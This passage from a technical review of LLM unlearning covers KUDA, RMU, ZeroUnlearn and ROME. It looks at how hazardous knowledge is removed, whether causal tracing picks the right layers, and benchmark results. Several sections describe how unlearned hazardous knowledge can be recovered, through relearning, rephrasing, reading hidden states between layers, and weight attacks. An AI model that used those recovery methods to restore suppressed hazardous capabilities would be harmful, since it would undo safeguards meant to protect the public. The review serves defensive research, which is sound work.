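KUDA can't change h(5), which holds everything the input and the first six layers contributed, including grammar and context. It directly changes only the feed-forward outputs m(6) to m(9), which in turn affect attention in layers 7 to 9. To change the direction of the sum, these outputs have to cancel or outweigh the rest of it. Fang and colleagues chose the last layer of the window because knowledge from the earlier layers has accumulated there.

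Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish removing the original content from outweighing it, which is easier. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that a model can lower the cosine by adding a large random vector. If the original activation h₀ is (1, 0) and h becomes (1, 10), the similarity drops from 1 to about 0.10, although the original component is unchanged. The dot product stays at 1, so a loss based on it would not improve. In their experiments, losses based on cosine similarity tended to make activations grow, and a dot-product loss did much less damage to the model for the same amount of unlearning. They didn't test KUDA, whose forgetting loss also relies on cosine similarity.

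A second loss discourages changes to other text. It is the average distance between the new and original hidden states over the retain set:

L_r = average of ‖h − h₀‖

KUDA adds the two losses without weighting them. L_r measures distance rather than angle, so it penalises a hidden state for growing longer, but only on retain-set text.

### Keeping the update away from retained text

Reducing the two losses can require opposite changes to the same matrix. Many unlearning methods handle this by multiplying the retaining loss by a weight. Fang and colleagues object that a weight adjusts only the relative size of the two changes and can't resolve a conflict in their direction. KUDA instead removes the part of each update that would most affect retained text.

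The output matrix turns a key k into W_out k, so adding an update ΔW to it changes the layer's output by ΔW k. If the keys of retained text have no component in the directions that ΔW responds to, their outputs stay exactly as they were. To find such directions, KUDA takes these steps for each selected layer:

1. Run retain-set text through the original model and save the keys k₁, …, kₙ.
2. Average their products to get the matrix C = (1/n) × (k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ).
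3. Split C into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … of length one. Each has a number λᵢ, which is the average squared size of the saved keys along that direction.
4. Keep the directions for which λᵢ is below a threshold τ, and add up their products uᵢuᵢᵀ to form the projection matrix P.
5. During training, replace each gradient G for W_out with G P before applying it.

With τ close to zero, KUDA would protect retained text almost perfectly but allow little forgetting, because the retained text and the text to be forgotten use many of the same directions. Suppose a layer had only three directions, with average squared sizes of 4, 0.01 and 0.0005. At τ = 0.002, KUDA could change only how the layer responds to the third. Raising τ to 0.02 would let it change the response to the second as well, allowing more forgetting but also more damage to retained text.

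If training applies the projected gradients without rescaling them, the average squared change in a layer's output for the saved keys is less than τ times the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The threshold τ therefore limits side effects only relative to the size of the update, so a large enough update can still do harm.

To set the two parameters, Fang and colleagues start with β = 0.1 and lower τ until their overall forgetting score drops below 0.9. They then choose a slightly larger τ and try β at 0.1, 1 and 2. To unlearn hazardous knowledge in Zephyr, they settle on τ = 0.002 and β = 2. For a model trained on the Harry Potter books, they need a τ forty times as large (0.08), with β = 0.1. They warn that the same settings can give different results on different hardware.

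The projection helped KUDA in a test that used harmless text on neighbouring subjects as the retain set, which made forgetting and retaining harder to separate. Compared with a weighted retaining loss, it raised KUDA's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, from 52.48 to 55.50 and slightly improved forgetting. It didn't help when used with RMU's loss, where the MMLU score was 51.22 with the projection and 51.85 without. On the Harry Potter books, it made RMU worse at both forgetting and retaining.

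Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the angle between the forgetting and retaining gradients. With RMU, the angle was mostly between 90° and 120°, so a step toward one goal tended to undo some progress on the other. With KUDA, it stayed around 90°, which is typical of unrelated directions in a space this large, so the two goals hardly interfered.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Fang and colleagues use three benchmarks:

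- **WMDP** asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with four options each.
- **MUSE** tests whether a method can remove Harry Potter books or BBC news articles from a model trained on them.
- **TOFU** tests the removal of facts about invented authors, which the model learned from question-and-answer pairs.

On WMDP, guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the hazardous questions and its MMLU score.

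| Model | Version | Hazardous questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | original | 51.60 | 58.13 |
| | RMU | 28.43 | 56.90 |
| | KUDA | 28.03 | 57.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 48.80 | 63.31 |
| | RMU | 27.73 | 58.33 |
| | KUDA | 26.28 | 60.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 56.47 | 73.01 |
| | RMU | 35.30 | 60.02 |
| | KUDA | 27.05 | 68.92 |

On Zephyr, the two methods perform about equally. KUDA's advantage is clear only on the newer models, especially Qwen3, where it causes more forgetting and lowers the MMLU score by 4 points instead of 13. Fang and colleagues suggest that RMU works poorly with Qwen3's architecture. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since they chose KUDA's settings separately for each model but say they took the baselines' settings from published work.

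### Updating attention as well

Fang and colleagues also changed the attention value matrices in the same four layers to test whether the update should exclude attention. These matrices determine what information attention takes from each token, while other matrices determine which tokens it draws on.

| Model | Output matrices only: hazardous / MMLU | Value matrices too: hazardous / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
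| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 28.03 / 57.14 | 33.20 / 33.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.28 / 60.64 | 25.92 / 52.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.05 / 68.92 | 26.53 / 45.76 |

Adding the value matrices to the update lowered Qwen3's MMLU score by another 23 points and increased forgetting by only half a point. In Zephyr, the larger update produced less forgetting. Fang and colleagues suggest that this update satisfied the forgetting loss by scrambling the context that attention gathers, instead of breaking the link between a question and its answer.

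This is good evidence for leaving attention out of KUDA's update, but weak evidence about where facts are stored. The larger update kept the settings of the smaller one, so it may have been too strong. No version changed attention alone. Updating the feed-forward layers could also lower the loss through a similar shortcut, because the loss rewards any change in the hidden state's direction, regardless of what information is removed.

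### Forgetting more than a retrained model

An unlearned model is supposed to match one that never saw the forget set, and this can be checked on MUSE. Fang and colleagues compare their unlearned models with models that had not seen the texts, which they consider approximately equivalent to retrained ones. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct text or answer.

| Test | Original | Retrained | RMU | KUDA |
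|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books: reciting the forgotten text | 99.59 | 14.35 | 7.04 | 0.05 |
| Books: questions on the forgotten text | 58.76 | 28.90 | 30.92 | 26.73 |
| Books: questions on retained text | 67.00 | 74.38 | 58.37 | 61.97 |
| News: reciting the forgotten text | 58.42 | 20.80 | 18.14 | 8.71 |
| News: questions on the forgotten text | 63.41 | 33.30 | 32.31 | 0.26 |
| News: questions on retained text | 54.96 | 54.68 | 38.95 | 53.08 |

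KUDA preserves more of the retained knowledge than RMU does, especially on news. But the model it produces scores 0.26 on the forgotten news, far below the target of 33.30 set by the retrained model. By this measure, unlearning moved the model from 30 points above the target to 33 points below it, which is slightly further away.

MUSE splits the BBC articles into forget and retain sets at random, and the retrained model's score shows that lack of knowledge alone can't explain this result. Either the unlearned model recognises questions about the forgotten articles and answers them unusually badly, or it has lost the ability to guess about any news outside the retain set. Testing it with questions about articles in neither set would distinguish these explanations. If the model does recognise the forgotten articles, it still retains a trace of its training on them.

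KUDA's summary metric, the knowledge removal degree (KRD), doesn't penalise such an overshoot. For each MUSE forgetting measure, it calculates

share removed = (original − max(unlearned, retrained)) / (original − retrained)

and then takes the harmonic mean of the shares, which is low if any one of them is low. Because of the maximum in the formula, a score of 0.26 counts as if it were 33.30. On news, KUDA therefore gets a full 1 for both recitation and questions. A third measure, based on whether outsiders can tell that the model saw the articles, gives 0.80, and the KRD comes to 0.92. The cap does stop methods from earning extra credit for excessive forgetting, but a model that answered every question about the forgotten text with nonsense would still get full marks for it.

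KUDA also overshoots on TOFU. When it was used to forget 5% of the authors, general performance barely changed (75.58, against 75.85 originally), but its forgetting score was 91.27, compared with 65.18 for a model retrained without that data. Its answers were also much further in meaning from the original ones, with a similarity of 10.73 against the retrained model's 73.60. These gaps count against Fang and colleagues' conclusion that KUDA behaves as if it had never seen the data.

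WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so Fang and colleagues treat chance accuracy, 25%, as the ideal. That may be too low, because a model trained without hazardous texts could presumably use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong options.

### Suppressed or removed?

A model can score low because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer uses it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes true forgetting from suppressed behaviour and weakened representations, and calls true forgetting an open challenge for large language models.

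Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would have been just as likely had the other answer been true. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then

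I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other.

KUDA is unlikely to meet this standard, because it leaves about 96% of the feed-forward weights and all the attention weights unchanged. Any trace of a fact in those weights is still there. KUDA could remove a fact completely only if the model stored it solely in the four output matrices, and causal tracing can't show that. The update certainly changes the hidden states that later layers receive. Those layers may still hold the knowledge but no longer get the input needed to retrieve it.

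Earlier work on model editing found that facts can survive in this way. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used ROME to "delete" facts from GPT-J by making it answer "dummy" instead. The edits hid the original answers from ordinary questioning. But when the researchers used the hidden states between layers to list 20 candidate answers per fact, the list included the deleted answer in 38% of cases. The answer often appeared among the likely words in the middle layers and disappeared before the output. After edits with MEMIT, which changes several layers, they recovered up to 89% of the facts in one dataset.

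Rephrasing the question also recovered the deleted answer in 29% of cases. Patil and colleagues then extended the edit to clear the answer from the intermediate hidden states, which reduced recovery there from 38% to 2.4%. Rephrasing still worked about 28% of the time, so a method that blocks one way of recovering a fact can fail to block another.

KUDA's design may help with the traces between layers, because it changes an intermediate hidden state and not just the output. Fang and colleagues tested its robustness in three other ways:

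- **Membership tests** try to tell whether a text was in the training data. KUDA's results were close to those of the retrained model on both MUSE datasets, while RMU did poorly on news.
- **Prompting** designed to bring back forgotten answers raised RMU's accuracy above the retrained model's. KUDA's stayed below it.
- **Quantization**, which stores weights with fewer bits and has undone other unlearning methods, brought no clear recovery on MUSE or WMDP.

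These results are encouraging, but the prompting test is easier to pass for a model that has unlearned too much. KUDA's model starts with a score of almost zero on the forgotten news, so it could recover a good deal of knowledge and still score below the retrained model.

### What further training brings back

Fang and colleagues don't report a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether the knowledge returns. Retraining on the same facts being tested would prove little, since it might just teach them again. Deeb and Roger instead retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test others that can't be guessed from them. If the model can recall the second group after retraining, those facts must still have been stored in it.

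Retraining brought back most of the unlearned knowledge in Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on facts left out of the retraining recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. The comparison included only unlearning that had lowered retained accuracy by no more than 5%.

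Their results also suggest that tests overstate robustness when the model learned the facts in a separate, later round of training, as in MUSE and TOFU. Fang and colleagues ran their membership and prompting tests on MUSE, so those results may not carry over to the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, which models learn during their main training.

The closest evidence on WMDP comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. One of the methods they tested was MLP Breaking, which Sondej and Yang designed and which resembles KUDA. It changes feed-forward layers so that their outputs on forget-set text are at right angles to the original outputs. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which was 57.6 before unlearning. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the retraining used other facts.

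| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU and plain MLP Breaking lost nearly all their effect. The two additions, CIR and MCU, made the unlearning last much better by steering it away from directions that many texts share. Sondej and Yang's CIR removes these directions from the quantities that determine each weight update. Xiao and colleagues' MCU removes them from the hidden states or feed-forward outputs before calculating the loss.

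Xiao and colleagues explain the fragility by looking at how activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across texts, and unlearning mainly changes the model along those. Further training on similar text uses the same directions, so it quickly repairs them. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction k is about

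1 − e^(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If cT = 1, relearning reverses 98% of the change in a direction with variance 4, but only 4% in one with variance 0.04. In the experiments, the dominant directions often recovered by more than 90%.

Other recent work also finds that unlearning is easy to reverse. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning restored about 27 points of WMDP accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, and about 30 after a newer version of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a failure to recover doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was removed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) covers methods that, like RMU, redirect hidden states. Attacks that modified the weights often restored accuracy to near the original level, but training on unrelated text did not.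 *BLADE* (2026) found that relearning also weakened the unlearning from two newer methods on TOFU, though the relearning used the forget set itself.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) hid a memorised secret in a small test model by editing different parts of it, and the choice of weights offered little protection against relearning. Training directly on the secret brought it back in three steps after an edit to a feed-forward block, and in one step after an edit to a value matrix. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence. This test is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because it trains the model on the answer itself.

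KUDA might last longer than RMU or plain MLP Breaking because its projection blocks updates along directions that retained text uses heavily, much as CIR blocks updates along common directions. But CIR filters both the activations and the gradients that determine an update, while KUDA filters only on the key side. Sondej and Yang also got their best results by identifying common directions from the forget set, whereas KUDA uses the retain set. For WMDP, the retain set is Wikipedia text, which may not share many of the directions common to texts on biology or cybersecurity. An attacker who trains on related material could still undo the changes KUDA makes along those directions.

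Sondej and Yang also found that unlearning tended to be reversible once it raised the loss on retained text by more than 0.1%. KUDA lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.0 point in Zephyr, 2.7 in Llama-3.1 and 4.1 in Qwen3. These drops make it likely that at least part of KUDA's unlearning is reversible, though they don't show that it crossed the 0.1% threshold, because accuracy and loss are different measures.

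## Are the layers with the highest scores the best ones to change?

The layers with the highest scores are usually not the best ones to change. Causal tracing identifies a broad region where changes tend to work, but the top-scoring layers within it can be a bad choice. A layer's score for a particular fact also predicts almost nothing about whether changing that layer will alter the fact. The best evidence for this comes from model editing. There is less evidence from unlearning, but it mostly agrees.

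### The case for following the scores

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test whether the feed-forward layers that tracing found in GPT-2 XL really hold facts. ROME inserts one new fact by changing one output matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Run "Space Needle" through the model after 50 short random openings. At the last subject token, average the vector that enters the output matrix. This is the key k\*.
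2. Search for a feed-forward output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the output matrix so that it maps k\* exactly to v\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W_out + (v\* − W_out k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

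where C summarises the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text, much like the matrix C in KUDA. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the name describes the edit as "rank-one". For any other key k, the layer's output moves by the correction v\* − W_out k\* multiplied by

(k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

This factor is 1 for the Space Needle's own key. If it were 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower's key, the edit would shift the layer's output for that key by a twentieth of the correction.

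Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where middle layers were best both for making the new fact hold under rephrasing and for leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged. Success on rephrased prompts peaked at the 18th layer, well inside the range that tracing had identified (layers 13 to 22). Edits at earlier or later tokens did badly on rephrased prompts, on similar subjects, or on both.

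In a larger test on 7,500 facts, the edited model preferred the new answer on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 87.9% on the rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. Both methods change just one layer, so the results depend on how the layer is edited as well as which layer is chosen.

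The match between tracing and editing is evidence for the scores, but ROME searches for a new v\* at every layer it tries, and that search can exploit whatever the later layers do with the output. A layer can therefore be a good place to write a new fact even if the old one was never stored there. The comparison also uses average curves, so it doesn't show whether tracing an individual fact identifies the layer to change.

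### Does a fact's own trace predict the edit?

Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, for a total of almost 5,900 edits.

They traced the same facts, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward outputs at a time. Each layer's score was its best result at any token position, as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They measured the success of an edit with a rewrite score:

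rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a high tracing score at layer 6 should be easier to change there. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

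| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The layer's tracing score for that fact | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, its tracing score for the fact adds a tenth of a percentage point.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation behind the 94.7% must come from the difference between that layer and the others. The result mainly supports avoiding the final layer. Because nearly every edit at the other layers succeeds, the tracing score also has little variation to predict.

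This ceiling can't explain the whole result, because tracing did no better where edits failed more often. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other methods: MEMIT across five layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. With one-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added 0.2 points. On rephrased prompts after ROME edits, the choice of layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points. This small gain is the most that tracing added on the standard editing task in any of these tests.

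Perhaps most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing again added only 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset of questions, other restoration windows, scores taken only at the last subject token, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

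Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. On this account, many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues would find that surprising. Both groups appear to cite the same 2021 study of layer order, by Zhao and colleagues, but Hase and colleagues cite it for the opposite claim, that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

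The best layer also depends on what the edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit damaged the model's general description of the subject, for example by making it treat an island as a university campus. Editing later layers generally did less of this damage, the opposite of the trend on their other measures. Including this measure in the overall score made the differences between layers smaller and moved the best region towards the middle of the model.

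### From inserting facts to erasing them

Where a fact is stored might matter more for removing it than for inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues tested removal as one of four variants of the editing task. The table shows the range of results across the four editing methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained by the layer | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
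| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite a noised subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Erasure is the closest of these to unlearning, and tracing was almost useless for it, adding no more than 0.5 points when the researchers measured erasure on rephrased prompts. They tested only the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase.

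The one partial success was fact forcing, in which the editor changes the weights until the model can answer from a noised prompt. Tracing added 2.7 points with one-layer fine-tuning and 3.2 with five-layer fine-tuning, but less than one point with ROME or MEMIT. By comparing the tasks, Hase and colleagues attributed the improvement to the noised prompt. Neither changing the target answer nor raising its probability instead of lowering it made much difference.

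This makes sense, since causal tracing measures which activations help a model recover from noise, and fact forcing edits the weights to produce the same recovery. But few people need a model that can answer questions about scrambled names. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better in the experiments than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

By contrast, the choice of layer explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in side effects on similar subjects in the erasure task, and the tracing results explained less than one percentage point more. So the side effects of a small edit to a single fact hardly depended on which layer was edited. Unlearning a whole domain changes the weights much more, and the choice of layer can then matter a great deal.

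### Averages and single facts

KUDA averages its scores over 1,000 facts, and the regressions say much less about that practice.

An invented example shows why. Suppose two facts have these tracing scores and edit results:

| | Layer 5: tracing score | Layer 5: edit success | Layer 20: tracing score | Layer 20: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Fact B | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
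| Average | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Choosing the layer with the highest average tracing score correctly gives layer 5, but using the scores for Fact B alone wrongly gives layer 20. In a regression on these four edits, the layer explains all the variation, so the tracing score adds nothing. The tracing score alone explains only about 17%.

The regression has to give this result because a layer's average score is the same for every fact, so the average adds no information once the regression includes the layer's number. Any predictive value the average has is counted under "layer". The GPT-J results therefore rule out tracing a fact to decide where to edit it, but not tracing many facts to find a generally suitable region.

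Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token. But they reject using a layer's tracing score to conclude that it is the best layer to edit. In their view, tracing shows where information travels as the model runs, which is a different question from where an intervention has the most effect.

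Still, the support for average scores is weaker than it may appear. In GPT-2 XL, the average tracing effect and the average success of edits both rise and fall smoothly with depth. Two smooth curves that peak in the same half of a model can match closely without one explaining the other. Neighbouring layers also give similar results on both measures, so the model's 48 layers don't provide 48 independent tests. Any other quantity that peaked near the 18th layer would have predicted the success of edits just as well.

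### Unlearning different groups of layers

Fang and colleagues put the average scores to a more direct test by running KUDA on other groups of layers in the same model. They measured forgetting and general ability each time:

| Layers | Why they chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | shallow, with the highest feed-forward scores | knowledge remained, general ability fell sharply |
| 6–9 | KUDA's own selection | good forgetting, little damage |
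| 12–15 | middle of the model | failed to remove the knowledge |
| 21–24 | deep | failed to remove the knowledge |
| 3–9 | feed-forward layers dominate | much better balance than 14–20 |
| 14–20 | attention dominates | much worse balance than 3–9 |

The last two groups contain seven layers each, so the number of layers can't explain the gap between them. The gap supports the scores in a broad sense, because changing feed-forward layers worked better in the region where their scores were high. But the two groups also differ in depth, and the experiment can't rule that out as the explanation.

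Within the high-scoring region, a layer's position mattered more than its score. Changing layers 3 to 6 failed, but layers 4 to 7 are within the workable range of 4 to 9. Replacing layer 3 with layer 7 is therefore enough to turn a failure into a reasonable result, even though layer 3 has one of the highest scores in the model.

Fang and colleagues believe that the first layers handle generic features. If so, that could explain the damage to general ability. It explains less well why the hazardous knowledge survived, because a model that has lost its generic features should do badly on every kind of question.

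KUDA's design may account for part of the pattern. It measures the forgetting loss at the last selected layer, so choosing a different group of layers also changes which hidden state has to be turned in a new direction. With layers 6 to 9, KUDA controls four of the ten feed-forward outputs that have been added to that hidden state. With layers 21 to 24, it controls four of 25, which may make the direction harder to change, wherever the model stores its facts. The projection threshold τ could also suit some depths better than others, because the size of the keys probably varies between layers. A fair comparison would require tuning the settings separately for each group.

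Consecutive layers had a slight advantage in tests that left one layer out of a run, but those tests provide little evidence about selections of layers scattered across the model.

### A different choice in the Llama models

Lin and colleagues also passed over the layers where the effect at the last subject token peaked, which were the bottom layers of the Llama models. They chose the middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt peaked. They report no scores for the bottom layers, so it is unknown how much harm editing them would do.

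ZeroUnlearn edits what a layer does at the last token of the subject, as ROME does. But the scores used to justify choosing the middle layers describe what those layers do at the end of the prompt, which is usually a different position. Tracing supplied a reason for choosing the middle layers, but the main reason seems to have been the observation that the bottom layers were unsafe to change.

ZeroUnlearn changes the output matrices of three layers. For each fact in the forget set, it steers the layer's output towards one that makes the model end its text instead of answering. It also removes any component of the new outputs that lies along the original ones. If each output has d numbers and there are n facts to forget, this blocks at most n of the d directions, so the closed-form version works best for small forget sets.

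To unlearn 1,000 facts at once, Lin and colleagues used a version trained by gradient descent. The table shows its CounterFact scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | Forgotten answers | Forgotten answers, rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 → 0.0 | 19.6 → 5.1 | 20.6 → 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7 → 0.0 | 22.5 → 2.3 | 23.4 → 13.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 14.9 → 0.4 | 12.9 → 3.0 | 13.3 → 9.5 |

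The original answers almost disappear, but the models also lose much of their knowledge of neighbouring facts, about 40% in the Llama models. On the question dataset zsRE, the same method only lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on the answers it was meant to forget from 33.8 to 25.3. Layers that allow almost complete forgetting on one dataset can therefore leave most of the knowledge accessible on another.

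The researchers also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability. When applied to the same three layers of Llama-3.2-3B for 50 CounterFact facts, NPO left the forgotten-answer score at 17.0, while ZeroUnlearn reduced it to 0.4. Letting NPO update every layer lowered its score only slightly, to 16.4. In this comparison, the choice of method affected the score far more than the choice between updating three layers and updating all of them.

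On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, being able to update more layers did help. On its first difficulty level, NPO lowered the score from 39.7 to 39.1 when it could update three layers, and to 35.9 when it could update all of them. ZeroUnlearn reached 35.7 with three layers.

The results also conflict with KUDA's if we compare only depth. Lin and colleagues edited layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, among others. Zephyr also has 32 layers, and KUDA did poorly on its layers 14 to 20. But the models differ, and so do the methods. KUDA pushes hidden states away from their original direction across whole passages of text, while Lin and colleagues' method redirects a subject's key to a neutral output, so a depth that suits one method may not suit the other.

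### The team that updated the first six layers

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, did the opposite and changed only layers 0 to 5. They were competing in a shared task whose organisers had trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to memorise invented creative writing and personal details, along with some real documents. Entrants had to make the models forget part of this material and retain the rest. The public data had 1,366 examples to forget and 1,414 to retain, and the final evaluation used a private set about twice as large.

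To find the layers, Agrawal and Huang traced 125 questions such as "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?" They noised the name and restored hidden states, not separate feed-forward outputs. Restoring hidden states tends to favour the lowest layers, because near the input, a clean hidden state at a name token mostly restores the name that the noise had hidden. This would happen even if the number were stored in a much higher layer. Their trace is good evidence that the early layers carry the person's identity, but rather weak evidence that they store the number.

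They then trained the selected layers to raise the loss on the forget set and keep it low on the retain set, giving the retain set more weight whenever its loss rose. The task's overall score is the average of three numbers: one for forgetting and retaining the memorised material, one for resisting attempts to detect the training data, and MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Forgetting and retaining | Resistance to detection | MMLU before | MMLU after | Overall |
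|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.509 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

The smaller model came second in its track. Its small drop in MMLU is no evidence that the early layers are safe to change, because the model started barely above 0.25, the score from guessing. The larger model did have general knowledge at the start, and it lost nearly all of it. KUDA and ZeroUnlearn report the same harm from changing layers near the input, so the entry hardly contradicts them. An entry could still score well despite this loss because MMLU counted for only a third of the total.

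Agrawal and Huang blame overfitting on the larger private dataset and suggest that bigger models need fewer update steps. Shorter trials on the public data support them to some extent. After eight passes through the data, the 7-billion-parameter model had these scores:

| Layers and modules trained | Forgetting and retaining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, attention and feed-forward | 0.587 | 0.391 |
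| 0–5, attention and feed-forward | 0.775 | 0.410 |
| 0–5, attention only | 0.378 | 0.472 |
| 0–5, feed-forward only | 0.572 | 0.477 |

Training only the feed-forward layers lowered MMLU by about three points, but it improved unlearning much more than training only attention did and nearly matched the unlearning score from training the whole model. This agrees with KUDA's result that feed-forward layers are the better part to change. However, the trials compare layers 0 to 5 with the full model but not with another group, such as layers 6 to 11, so they show that a restricted update can work without showing that tracing found the right layers.

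Which layers are best to change may also depend on how the model learned the material to be forgotten. The organisers had added theirs in a separate round of training, as in MUSE and TOFU, whereas KUDA compared layers using hazardous knowledge from a model's main training. Changing some layers might affect facts learned late and by rote but not older knowledge.

### Targeting the lookup stage

All these studies measure success mainly by what a model answers immediately after the change. If changes at many layers can override a fact, that measure will make many layers look equally suitable. Differences between the layers may appear only when someone tries to recover the fact.

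*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility. The researchers distinguished methods that pick components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from a method that searches for the stage at which feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's attributes. They unlearned and edited facts about athletes' sports and facts from the CounterFact dataset in several models, including Gemma-7B.

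Changing only the lookup layers made the forgetting more robust than changing components picked by their effect on the output, even where the immediate forgetting looked similar. The facts were harder to recover by asking for them in another format, such as multiple choice, or by retraining the model to bring them back. There were also fewer side effects.

This is the best argument that location matters for unlearning, but it also counts against using a plain tracing score to choose the location. A component can restore an answer by looking up the fact, carrying the result to the end of the prompt, or turning the result into a word. Changing a component that does either of the last two blocks one route to the answer but leaves the lookup intact, so another prompt or a little retraining can still recover it. KUDA's causal effect does not distinguish between these roles. A score measured only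 at the subject's tokens would come closer to isolating the lookup, but in some Llama models it would also pick out the bottom layers that Lin and colleagues found unsafe to edit.

### How much does the score add to depth?

The choice of layer explains 64% to 93% of the variation in how well a single fact is erased, and adding the fact's tracing score explains at most 0.3 percentage points more. The average score across a whole model probably does help to find a region of layers to change. Meng and colleagues used it to find layers where edits generalised well, and in Zephyr it separates layers 3 to 9 from the attention-dominated layers above them, where KUDA worked much worse.

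Within the region, the choice of layers depends mostly on depth and on trial and error. KUDA and ZeroUnlearn both avoid the peak because their designers had seen changes near the input do harm. In Zephyr, skipping the first four layers and updating the next four would have selected layers 4 to 7, which are inside the range that works, without any tracing.

A rule that picks layers at a fixed fraction of the model's height might fail in a model that handles facts at an unusual depth, and tracing could help there. One could test this by taking several models whose high-scoring bands lie at different depths and comparing the traced window in each with the fixed-fraction window. If the traced windows don't give better results, the time would be better spent on trial updates.

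## Can one choice of layers serve every fact?

For inserting new facts, editing one well-chosen layer works almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. The evidence on unlearning is more divided. KUDA updates the same four layers of a given model for every forget set, and this has worked on both Harry Potter and computer security material. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer separately for each token of an answer, which beat the best fixed layer in its tests.

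### One trace per model

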